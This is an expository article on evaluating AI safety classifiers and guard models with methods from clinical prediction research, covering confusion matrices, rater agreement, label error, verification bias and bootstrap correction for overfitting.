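# Judging AI safety classifiers with the methods of clinical prediction research

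## Safety classifiers, clinical prediction models and the measures they share

A safety classifier is a model that reads another AI model's output and labels or scores it as harmful or harmless. Some safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained specifically for this task. Others are general language models that an evaluator has instructed to act as judges. A clinical prediction model similarly estimates the probability that a patient has or will develop a condition. Medical statisticians have developed methods for testing such models on small groups of patients and for checking whether a result from one hospital holds in another. People who test safety classifiers often face similar problems, with few labelled cases, labels that experts dispute, and deployment conditions that differ from the test conditions. Many of the medical methods therefore apply to safety classifiers,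 though some fail when harmful outputs are very rare or when users try to evade the classifier.

### Blocking outputs and scoring them

A safety classifier filters what passes between a model and its users. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes guard models as monitors that check prompts and responses against a safety policy and block or flag violations, without any change to the main model. Choi and colleagues' guard has 7 billion parameters and covers finance, medicine and law. They trained it on 56,653 labelled samples to answer "safe" or "unsafe". It classifies the prompt and, if one is supplied, the response. They built it because general guards miss harmful content expressed in technical vocabulary. One example is a request for ways to hide large "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding it can mislead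 anyone who relies on the valuation.

A filter can let a harmful output through or block a harmless one, and developers trade one error against the other. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a guard to a local linguistic context, tracks false alarms because they annoyed users and raised maintenance costs in its developers' own deployments. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the term "safety margin" for the benign and low-risk requests that its classifiers block to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. It made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic reported fewer false alarms with the later Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5 at launch, but said that the classifiers would still block some benign uses. A flag can also lead to a warning instead of a block. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), the guard places its explanation of the problem before the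 user's request, and the main model then answers with that warning in its context.

In safety testing, an evaluator sends a model a batch of dangerous requests and uses a classifier to count the harmful responses rather than block them. Developers may use the resulting rate to compare models or to decide on a release, but classifier errors will distort it. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk medical queries, uses classifiers for both filtering and measurement. Three guards filtered the queries sent to the tested models, and a separate judge model decided whether each response was unsafe. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the harmful queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the benign clinical queries, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. OpenAI's moderation endpoint blocked almost no benign queries but only 46% of the harmful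 ones. The study also measured how many harmful responses still reached the user with each guard in place, and any mistakes by the judge would affect those figures.

### Patients and outputs

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of models in clinical use. QRISK3 estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and British primary care doctors use it when discussing lifestyle changes or statins. The CRASH tool estimates the risk that a patient with traumatic brain injury will die or be severely disabled within six months, which is 59% for one hypothetical 54-year-old. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prognostic models, which predict future outcomes, from diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present now.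 QRISK3 and CRASH are both prognostic. A safety classifier is closer to a diagnostic model, because any harmful content is already in the text when the classifier reads it.

Clinical models produce a probability, but many guards produce a word, which has to be converted to a score. *TWGuard* describes how to do this for the Llama Guard design. The guard's first token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the guard assigns that token a probability *p*. The harm score is *p* if the token is "unsafe" and 1 − *p* if it is "safe", so a guard that answers "safe" with probability 0.97 gives the output a score of 0.03. Whether 3 in 100 such outputs are harmful depends on the guard's calibration. With this conversion, both kinds of model give each case a number between 0 and 1, and someone chooses a threshold above which to act.

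In *Developing clinical prediction models*, Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) advise researchers to define five things before building a model: the target population, the outcome, the setting, the user and the decision the model will inform. The same five points apply to safety classifiers.

| | Clinical model (QRISK3) | Safety classifier (a guard on a chat service) |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A patient in primary care | An output, together with the prompt it answers |
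| Outcome | Cardiovascular disease within ten years | A harm label: harmful or harmless under a stated policy |
| Setting | General practice in the UK | The deployment, with its own users and topics |
| User | The doctor and the patient | The operator of the service |
| Decision | Lifestyle changes or a statin | Block the output, let it pass or send it for review |

The match is weakest in the outcome row. Many clinical models predict death, which is not in dispute once it has happened, whereas a harm label is usually a person's judgement under a policy. Some users of AI systems also reword their requests to get past a safety classifier, a problem without a clinical parallel because patients do not alter their blood tests to mislead a risk model.

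### The confusion matrix

This section uses a hypothetical classifier to define the basic measures. An evaluator trains a logistic regression on 600 labelled outputs, 60 of them harmful. Logistic regression is a formula that adds up weighted features of a case and turns the sum into a probability. This one uses 12 features, such as the length of the output or the number of numbered steps in it. In deployment only one output in 1,000 is harmful, so a random sample would contain hardly any harmful outputs. The evaluator therefore uses an enriched test set of 1,000 new outputs, selected so that 200 are harmful. At the chosen threshold, the classifier flags 180 of the 200 harmful outputs and 16 of the 800 harmless ones.

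Those counts make up a confusion matrix, a table that compares the classifier's decisions with the reference labels, which are the judgements the evaluator treats as correct.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 (true positives) | 16 (false positives) | 196 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 784 (true negatives) | 804 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Writing TP, FP, FN and TN for the four cells, the measures are:

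- Sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 180 / 200 = 90%.
- Specificity, the share of harmless outputs that it leaves alone: TN / (TN + FP) = 784 / 800 = 98%.
- Positive predictive value, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful: TP / (TP + FP) = 180 / 196 = 92%.
- Prevalence, the share of all cases that are harmful: (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).

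Sensitivity uses only the harmful column and specificity uses only the harmless one, so adding more harmless outputs of the same kind to the test would change neither. The positive predictive value uses the top row, which includes both columns, so it changes with the prevalence. The evaluator set the prevalence in this test set at 20%, compared with 10% in the training data and 0.1% in deployment, where the positive predictive value will be far below 92%.

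Machine-learning papers use other names for these quantities. Recall is sensitivity, precision is positive predictive value, and the false positive rate is one minus specificity. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* reports "harmful accuracy" and "harmless accuracy", which are similar to sensitivity and specificity but stricter. A prediction counts as correct only if the guard's explanation also agrees with the reference explanation. Many guard papers, including *ExpGuard*, report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It leaves out true negatives, and it changes with prevalence because precision does.

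Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, can hide large differences in how many harmful cases classifiers miss. *RealGuard* (2026) compares guards on judging whether a response is harmful. Llama Guard 3 has an accuracy of 76% and Roblox Guard 83%, but their sensitivities are 54% and 86%, so Llama Guard 3 misses nearly half of the harmful responses and Roblox Guard about one in seven. Every measure in this family also depends on the threshold, so evaluators add the AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones across all thresholds.

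### Why medicine became strict

Clinical prediction models are easy to make. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues count more than 400 for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 300 for cardiovascular disease, but very few are in routine use. A model often performs very well on the data used to build it and much worse on new patients, even from the same population. A doctor who relies on its performance on the original data may treat the wrong people.

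*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a review that was repeatedly updated as researchers published new models. Its final update, completed in 2022, covers 381 new prognostic models and 225 tests of existing ones on new data. The reviewers rated 545 of these 606 at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. The most common fault was too small a sample (67%), followed by incomplete or inappropriate measurement of performance (56%). In 41%, the researchers had not properly allowed for overfitting, the tendency of a model to fit chance patterns in its training data. Only about a quarter had calibration plots.

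The median new model used data from 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome. The hypothetical safety classifier, with 600 outputs and 60 harmful ones, is in the same range. A quarter of the 606 had sound data and study design and failed only on the statistical analysis, so their faults could have been avoided without more patients.

A high risk of bias does not prove that a model is bad. The reviewers inferred from the studies' methods that the models would probably perform worse in practice than the papers reported. The studies they rated at low risk of bias fit that inference. Among these, the c statistic (the clinical name for the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 in studies that developed a model and from 0.56 to 0.78 in tests on outside data. But all 22 outside tests came from a single study of 411 patients at one British centre, so the comparison is rough.

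Results for safety classifiers can vary at least as widely from one test to another. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, the 2-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma stopped over 98% of harmful queries. Choi and colleagues ran the 9-billion-parameter version on the medical prompts in their own test set and got an F1 score of 38.5%. The two results do not contradict each other, because the versions and measures differ, but they make it hard to say how well ShieldGemma spots medical harm without naming the test.

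Medical researchers have two main tools against such problems, and earlier versions of both existed before the pandemic. TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline, a list of what researchers should disclose about a prediction model. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out its 27 items, which apply to both regression and machine learning and replace a 2015 version. Researchers who follow it report how representative their data are, the qualifications of anyone who made subjective judgements about the outcome, how they arrived at the sample size, how they chose a threshold, and confidence intervals for performance. These items would need little rewording for a safety classifier. The main results tables in *ExpGuard* would not meet the item on confidence intervals, because they give F1 scores without them. The guideline also clarifies the term "validation data", which often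 means data for tuning a model in machine learning but data for testing a finished model in medicine. TRIPOD+AI covers only disclosure, so a badly designed study can still comply with all of it.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for judging a study's design. The tool has 34 questions, 16 on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it, in four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Risk of bias here means the potential for systematic error, in either direction, in the estimate of a model's performance for its target population. Assessors can apply the tool strictly, as in *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, where a single "no" or "probably no" put a whole domain at high risk. Several of the questions transfer directly to safety classifiers, including whether training cases leaked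 into the test set, whether the sample was large enough, and whether researchers who used methods to even out the classes still tested the model on data without that correction. The enriched test set in the example, with harmful outputs 200 times as common as in deployment, would probably get a "no" on the last of these questions unless the evaluator adjusted the results to the real prevalence.

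## Choosing the test outputs and deciding which are harmful

Before collecting test outputs, an evaluator has to specify the decision the classifier will inform, the outputs it will classify in use, and what counts as harm. Sensitivity and specificity mean little without this information, because a classifier that detects 90% of harmful outputs under one definition of harm may detect far fewer under another.

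### The decision, the population and the definition

The decision determines what people should label. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) separates intent (an attempt to cause or obtain harm) from content (harmful material in the conversation). Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses. The conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. An operator who only wants to keep harmful text away from users would call it harmless, but a company's security team looking for repeat abusers would want it flagged, so a single label per conversation cannot serve both.

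Labels on prompts are a poor substitute for labels on outputs. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from seven open-weight models to about 6,000 prompts. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.66% of the 41,944 responses were harmful, and the prompt and response labels matched in 50.46% of the prompt-response pairs. Most of the mismatches were safe responses to prompts labelled malicious. However, in two of the four source datasets, "malicious" meant an attempt to override the model's instructions, so the gap does not accurately measure how often models refuse harmful requests.

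Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, advise testing a model on data that represent the people and setting it is for. Their example of a poor match is UK Biobank, which recruited only people aged 40 to 69 and so leaves a model's performance in younger and older patients uncertain. A safety classifier's population depends on both the users and the model that writes the outputs. In the data from Mishra and colleagues, 509 prompts drew a harmful response from at least one of seven models, but only 18 drew one from all seven. Outputs from last year's model may therefore be a poor test for a classifier that will screen outputs from this year's model.

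Medical researchers often recruit every eligible patient over a fixed period, which stops them from picking convenient cases. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, cite an analysis of 31 meta-analyses in which studies that did not recruit this way overestimated accuracy by 50%. An evaluator with deployment logs can do the same by taking all outputs from a given week, or a random sample of them.

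Researchers defining harm have to decide whether a compliant but useless answer counts. For example, a model may agree to explain how to make a poison and then give a recipe too vague to follow. *DoubtProbe* (2026) defines a response as harmful only if it materially assists the request, so the vague recipe is safe. The raters for the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counted a response as a successful attack if it complied, was relevant to the attacker's goal and, for technical requests, had enough detail for an expert to assess its accuracy. A detailed but incorrect recipe could therefore still count as a successful attack.

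The definition of harm can change the number of harmful cases several times over. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) uses a dataset of 330 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. None of the responses is an explicit refusal, but human labelers judged only 73 to be successful attacks. A classifier that treated every non-refusal as harmful would flag all 330 and have a positive predictive value of 22% against the human labels, even though it had applied its own definition perfectly.

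Short written definitions leave many such questions open. Berlin and Swanda had one language model label the same conversations under several definitions, including four published ones. The labels differed on between 3 and 20 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech, and on between 209 and 587 for non-violent crime, a category that runs from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing. Their remedy is a long rulebook for each category, with rulings on borderline cases such as criticism of a public figure's professional performance. The harassment rulebook has more than 300 lines. The evaluator should write the definition, whatever its length, before seeing the classifier's results, because otherwise the definition can drift towards whatever the classifier flags.

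### Raters, blinding and adjudication

Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* that labels from a single expert contain both noise and systematic bias, and they recommend using several experts. In a sound procedure, two or more raters independently label each output using the written definition, without seeing the classifier's result. A further rater or a majority vote settles disagreements.

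Blinding matters because a rater who knows that a test was positive tends to search harder for the disease. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a similar effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, who assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Those who saw labels suggested by a language model adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels, and the model's measured performance rose significantly when scored against the resulting labels. The suggestions did not save time. Assigning themes differs from judging harm, but both allow more than one defensible answer, so raters who only review a classifier's verdicts will probably inflate its measured performance too.

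Adjudication can also favour the classifier. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, people labelled 600 jailbreak attempts, then relabelled and adjudicated every case on which they and the automatic evaluator had disagreed. They relabelled the cases blind, which is a safeguard, but if raters revisit only the disagreements, agreement can only rise, because nobody rechecks the cases in which the person and the evaluator made the same mistake. Relabelling a random sample of the agreements as well would give some idea of how common these shared mistakes are.

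### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who call almost everything harmless will agree most of the time whether or not they can recognise harm. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own overall rate of "harmful" labels. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Mishra and colleagues had two people label 1,050 responses, and the totals they report imply this table:

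| | Second rater: harmful | Second rater: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: harmful | 93 | 68 | 161 |
| First rater: harmless | 10 | 879 | 889 |
| Total | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

The raters agree on 93 + 879 = 972 of the 1,050 responses, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.926. Chance agreement is (161/1,050 × 103/1,050) + (889/1,050 × 947/1,050) = 0.779. Kappa is therefore (0.926 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779) = 0.147 / 0.221, or about 0.66.

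A single figure does not show how the two raters differed. The first rater called 56% more responses harmful than the second did, which suggests that they used different thresholds for harm and did not just make occasional careless errors. Of the 171 responses that at least one rater called harmful, both called only 93 harmful. If an evaluator took the first rater's labels as the truth and scored the second rater as a classifier, the second rater's sensitivity would be 58%.

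Kappa also depends on prevalence. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests language models in the role of mental health counsellors, a model and a human annotator agreed on 86.8% of items but had a kappa of only 0.327. About nine in ten of the items were harmful, so chance would have produced about 80% agreement. Some researchers also report an adjusted version, 2p_o − 1, which is 0.85 for the table above. This version sets chance agreement at 50% whatever the prevalence, so a large number of easy harmless outputs will raise it. Publishing the full table is better because readers can calculate any of these measures from it, though none of them can reveal a mistake that both raters made.

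### How far people agree about harm

Recent studies find moderate to good human agreement on harmfulness. *Rating the Raters* (2026) covers comments that people scored on ten items related to hate speech. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) covers prompts that a strong guard model misclassified, so they are harder than average. Two of the studies below use Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two raters and ordered scales.

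| Source | What people labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mu | 400 responses to jailbreak attempts, as failed, partly successful or successful | α = 0.82 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 1,050 responses from seven models | κ = 0.66 |
| *Rating the Raters* | Comments, on the hate speech item | α = 0.66 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | 225 prompts from a deliberately borderline set | κ = 0.55 |

These figures depend on the difficulty of the cases as well as the care of the raters, so they do not rank the studies by quality. Agreement also varies by category. When three people applied the rulebooks of Berlin and Swanda, they were not unanimous about intent for 23 conversations per 1,000 in hate speech, 43 in harassment and 301 in non-violent crime.

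### Language models as labellers

Berlin and Swanda argue that a language model should produce the reference labels. For non-violent crime, three models from different companies disagreed on 84 conversations per 1,000, while three people using the same rulebook disagreed on 301. In the 91 cases where the human majority and the model majority disagreed on intent, Berlin and Swanda found that people had often filed the conversation under a neighbouring category or reacted to alarming words without working through the rules. A model rereads the whole rulebook each time and needs no retraining when the rules change. Mishra and colleagues offer some support, since their model judge agreed with the first human rater on 95.4% of responses, more often than the two human raters agreed with each other.

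Models may agree because they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The paper treats *n* judges with average error correlation ρ as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these three were equivalent to about 1.4. On a set of safety comparisons, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

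Berlin and Swanda chose models from different companies because models in one family share biases. This may not help much, because Hossain and colleagues found almost the same error correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between models from one company (0.40). Pairing a leading model with a smaller open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different type of automatic judge.

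Guard models label outputs less consistently. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), agreement among three of them ranged from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.66, and each was more sensitive to some kinds of harm than to others.

Using a model to label the test outputs can also distort the results. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, because the key marked shared mistakes as correct, and it understated the scores of more accurate models. A test labelled by a model would likewise understate the performance of a safety classifier that was better than that model.

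For a test set of 1,000 outputs, human labels are affordable and seem the safer choice. A model could perhaps serve as an extra rater to help find gaps in the definition. For training sets of tens of thousands of outputs, model labels may be the only practical option. In that case, people should label a random sample of the data to measure the model's errors.

### What label error does to the results

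The running example has 200 harmful and 800 harmless test outputs. Suppose the raters mistakenly label 1% of the harmless ones, or 8 outputs, as harmful. A perfect classifier flags the 200 harmful outputs and leaves the other 8 alone, so it appears to catch 200 of 208 and to have a sensitivity of 96%. No classifier could score higher on this test except by repeating the raters' mistakes. (The same error rate does much more damage at the deployment prevalence of 0.1%, where mislabelled outputs would outnumber harmful ones by about ten to one.)

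For the example classifier, which flags 180 of the harmful outputs and 16 of the harmless ones, the effect depends on which outputs the raters get wrong:

| Labelling error | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% |
| 8 harmless outputs labelled harmful, at random | 87% | 98% |
| 8 harmless outputs labelled harmful, all of which the classifier also flags | 90% | 99% |
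| 10 harmful outputs labelled harmless, at random | 90% | 97% |
| 10 harmful outputs labelled harmless, all of which the classifier also misses | 95% | 98% |

Random label errors make the classifier look slightly worse, while errors shared by the labels and the classifier make it look better. Shared errors are more dangerous because they hide real failures. In the last row, ten real misses are counted as correct decisions. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reports the same pattern more generally, with independent label errors commonly leading to underestimates of accuracy and strongly correlated ones to overestimates. In a constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the reference test detects only half of all typhoid cases. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to reach 96% when its errors among typhoid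 patients have a correlation of 0.4 with those of the reference test.

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference label was a person's reading of the same image the system had read. One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% against readers of the same X-rays and 47.9% against a three-dimensional scan that two specialists had read blind. The two evaluations also differed in size and patients (the first had only 20 X-rays), so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But if a lesion does not show on the X-ray, the reader and the system will both miss it, even if the reader is blinded.

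Safety labels carry a similar risk. A rater without financial training may see nothing wrong with advice on hiding "haircuts" in asset valuations, and a general-purpose safety classifier may miss it for the same reason. Statistical correction does not help much here. The simulations in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compared several correction methods, and all performed poorly when the errors of the test and the reference were correlated. The evaluator needs information that the classifier did not have. For technical harms, this could be a specialist's judgement or, in the case of malicious code, the result of running it on an isolated machine.

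### Test cases that are too clear-cut

Accurate labels do not help if the evaluator has chosen the wrong outputs. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, define a spectrum effect as a difference in a test's sensitivity or specificity that depends on the characteristics of the patients or their disease. The problem is worst when researchers recruit people with obvious disease and healthy people separately. Pavlou and colleagues call these groups "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy", and cite a review of 184 studies in which this design overestimated diagnostic performance threefold.

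An enriched test set can easily take this form. If the evaluator takes the 200 harmful outputs from a collection of blatant attacks and the 800 harmless ones from everyday chat about recipes and homework, the classifier will hardly ever have to distinguish a chemistry lesson from instructions for making a weapon. Because harmful outputs are rare, it is hard to avoid selecting them separately to some extent. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues report in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that they had to use such a design for hearing screening in schools because prevalence was very low, although they knew the objection to it.

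The size of the effect varies. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found no material change in pooled accuracy after excluding four studies with separate control groups, although only five studies remained. A test set can also be too hard. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) used two samples to test an automatic scorer that detects unsupported factual claims, with another language model's labels as the reference. The scorer's sensitivity was 66% on a sample weighted towards difficult cases and 97% on a balanced one. The difficult sample is useful for finding faults, but the two figures are not interchangeable.

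After labelling, evaluators can also make a test too easy by dropping outputs on which the raters were unsure or the classifier gave no clear verdict. Pavlou and colleagues advise keeping unclear results and counting them as errors. An unclear verdict on a harmful output would then count as a miss, and one on a harmless output as a false alarm. Evaluators can report the outputs that divided the raters in a separate row of results.

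### When people label only the flagged outputs

Labelling only the outputs that the classifier flags, which medical researchers call partial verification, distorts estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Evaluators may do this because labelling is expensive and most outputs are harmless. In the running example, people would label the 196 flagged outputs and find 180 harmful and 16 harmless. The positive predictive value, 92%, would be correct. But the 20 harmful outputs that the classifier missed are all among the 804 unlabelled ones, so sensitivity would seem to be 180 of 180, or 100%. Specificity would seem to be zero, because every harmless output with a label is a false alarm.

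The remedy is to label a random part of the unflagged outputs and weight the results:

1. Label all 196 flagged outputs, which gives 180 true positives and 16 false positives.
2. Draw a random quarter of the 804 unflagged outputs, which is 201, and label those. On average, 5 will be harmful and 196 harmless.
3. Multiply both counts by four, because each labelled output stands for four. This gives an estimated 20 misses and 784 true negatives.
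4. Calculate sensitivity as 180 / (180 + 20) = 90% and specificity as 784 / (784 + 16) = 98%.

These match the results of labelling everything, with 397 labels instead of 1,000. Berlin and Swanda sampled similarly. They took a larger share of the conversations that their system flagged as suspicious, then weighted the results to match the mix of conversations in the full traffic.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show that the correction can change estimated sensitivity greatly and that the corrected figure can depend on a few biopsy results. In their hypothetical cancer screening study, 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these patients and find 50 cancers, then biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find 5. Among the patients with biopsies, sensitivity is 50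 of 55, or 91%. Weighting the results to account for patients without biopsies lowers it to 57%. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found 2 cancers instead of 5, the corrected figure would have been 77%, and with 1 cancer it would have been 87%.

The safety example has the same weakness. A random quarter with 3 misses would put sensitivity at 94%, one with 7 would put it at 87%, and one with none would put it at 100% again. Cronin and Vickers mention a study of cervical cancer testing that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because its sample contained no missed cases. They calculate that a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. Evaluators should therefore report the number of misses they found as well as the corrected percentage. They can usually find more by sampling heavily from outputs that scored just below the threshold, but they then need to record each output's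 chance of selection and weight by its inverse.

The correction assumes that only the classifier's result affects which outputs people label. User complaints do not meet this condition, because users are more likely to report some harms than others. The labels also need to be equally accurate for flagged and unflagged outputs. If specialists check the flagged outputs and a quick automatic check covers the rest, some harmful outputs that the classifier missed will be counted as correct decisions, and weighting cannot fix this error.

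## Measuring overfitting when labelled cases are few

Statisticians call a classifier's performance on its training data its apparent performance. Optimism is the amount by which apparent performance exceeds performance on new cases from the same source. A simple model trained on tens of thousands of cases has almost no optimism. With only 60 harmful outputs in the training data, optimism can be large, so the evaluator needs to estimate it before trusting any result from those data.

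### Why a model looks better on its own training data

Fitting a logistic regression means finding the weights that best separate harmful from harmless outputs in the sample. Some of the differences between the two groups are due to chance. Suppose the 60 harmful outputs in the running example happen to contain more semicolons than the harmless ones. Semicolons then get a positive weight, just as a real sign of harm would. That weight improves the AUROC on the 600 training outputs and slightly worsens it on any others. Each extra feature adds another opportunity for a chance difference, and these differences are larger when there are fewer harmful outputs.

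Collins and colleagues demonstrate the effect with data from CRASH-2, a clinical trial with 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. They predicted death from four real predictors (age, sex, blood pressure and a score for level of consciousness) and ten that were pure noise. They fitted a model to all the patients and treated its c statistic, 0.815, as the true value. They drew 500 samples at each of several sizes from 200 to 10,000 patients, fitted the model to each sample and recorded its apparent c statistic. In small samples this ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, and on average it was well above 0.815. A researcher with 200 patients, about 30 of whom had died, could have reported a nearly perfect model by luck. In very large samples the overestimate almost disappeared.

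Ten useless predictors out of 14 is a harsh test, and a researcher who chose predictors from earlier evidence would probably see less optimism. But an evaluator who gives a safety classifier every feature that is easy to compute may include a similar proportion of useless ones.

### Random splits, cross-validation and the bootstrap

Internal validation estimates how a model will perform in the population its training data came from. Researchers mostly use one of three methods, shown here for the 600 outputs in the running example.

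| Method | Procedure | Harmful outputs for training | Harmful outputs for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Train on a random 420 outputs and test on the other 180 | 42 | 18 |
| 10-fold cross-validation | Divide the outputs into ten groups, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been the test | 54 each time | 6 each time, 60 in total |
| Bootstrap | Train on all 600, then refit on random resamples to estimate the optimism | 60 | 60 |

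After cross-validation, the evaluator trains the final classifier on all 600 outputs and reports the average result from the ten tests. Only the random split permanently excludes some outputs from training.

Clinical statisticians advise against randomly splitting small samples because both parts end up too small. Collins and colleagues tried a 70/30 split on samples from CRASH-2. With 200 patients, they trained the model on 140 and tested it on 60, about nine of whom would have died. The c statistic on the test part varied widely and was too low on average, since a model built on 140 patients is worse than one built on 200. Testing on only 10% of patients made the results vary even more. The bootstrap came closest to the true value. In large samples all the methods agreed, so splitting had no advantage there either.

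Random splits also make it easy to cheat, even unintentionally. An evaluator who gets a poor result on 18 harmful outputs can keep re-splitting the data until the result improves.

### The bootstrap correction

The bootstrap imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the one the evaluator has. With hypothetical results for the running example, the steps are:

1. Train the classifier on all 600 outputs and calculate its AUROC on the same outputs. This apparent AUROC is 0.93.
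2. Draw 600 outputs at random from the original 600, putting each one back before drawing the next. The resample will contain some outputs several times and leave others out. On average it has about 380 different outputs.
3. Train a new classifier on the resample, repeating every step that produced the original classifier.
4. Calculate the new classifier's AUROC on its own resample and on the original 600 outputs. The first minus the second is one estimate of the optimism.
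5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 500 times and take averages. The refitted classifiers average 0.95 on their own resamples and 0.89 on the original data, so the optimism is 0.06.
6. Subtract the optimism from the apparent AUROC: 0.93 − 0.06 = 0.87.

The evaluator cannot observe the whole population that the 600 outputs came from, so they estimate the drop in performance between the 600 and the population by measuring the drop between a resample and the 600. The two drops should be similar because the resample was drawn from the 600 much as the 600 were drawn from the population. The evaluator then discards the refitted classifiers and keeps the one trained on all 600.

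An AUROC of 0.93 means the classifier ranks a harmful output below a harmless one in 7% of pairs. At 0.87 it does so in 13%, nearly twice as many. The same steps work for other measures, including sensitivity and the calibration slope, which falls below 1 when a model is overfitted.

In step 3, it is easy to forget that choosing features is part of the fitting. Suppose the evaluator began with 40 features and kept the 12 that best separated the 600 outputs. Each resample then has to start again from all 40. If the evaluator refits only the weights of the chosen 12, the bootstrap estimate will leave out the optimism that came from choosing them.

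This mistake is common in medicine. Meehan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, reviewed 308 models and judged that only 35 (11.4%) had adequate internal validation. Researchers had attempted it for 233 models, but for 84 of these they used a random split, which the reviewers counted as inadequate. That rule may be too strict for the larger datasets, but most of the resampling was inadequate too. Only 25 of the 110 cross-validated models and 9 of the 38 bootstrapped ones met the standard. To meet it, researchers had to repeat all selection and tuning inside the validation or choose the predictors in advance.

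A corrected AUROC describes average performance and can hide instability in the scores of individual cases. Riley and colleagues' work on uncertain risk estimates presents a simulation in which models built on different small samples gave the same person risks anywhere from 0 to 1. The models had one real predictor and ten noise variables. The spread narrowed as the samples grew to 5,000. If a safety classifier is trained on few cases, a different batch of training outputs might have reversed its decision on a particular output, even with about the same overall AUROC.

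### When a held-out set is the better choice

Collins and colleagues accept splitting the data when a model is too complex to refit many times, or when legal restrictions prevent researchers from combining two datasets. They recommend splitting only once and making both parts very large.

Bootstrapping and cross-validation assess the procedure that produced a model, while a held-out set tests one particular model. An evaluator who buys a finished guard from another company cannot repeat that procedure, so they need new labelled outputs to test the guard. The 1,000 test outputs in the running example are new because the evaluator collected them separately, so using them for testing did not reduce the training data.

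The bootstrap is still useful in that case because it needs no extra labels. The evaluator can run it before paying to have the 1,000 test outputs labelled, and abandon the classifier if 0.87 is too low.

### How many training cases a classifier needs

For years, medical researchers aimed for at least ten events per predictor, where an event is a patient with the outcome. The running example has 60 harmful outputs and 12 features, which gives five events per predictor. Meehan and colleagues estimated a median of about four events per predictor in psychiatry.

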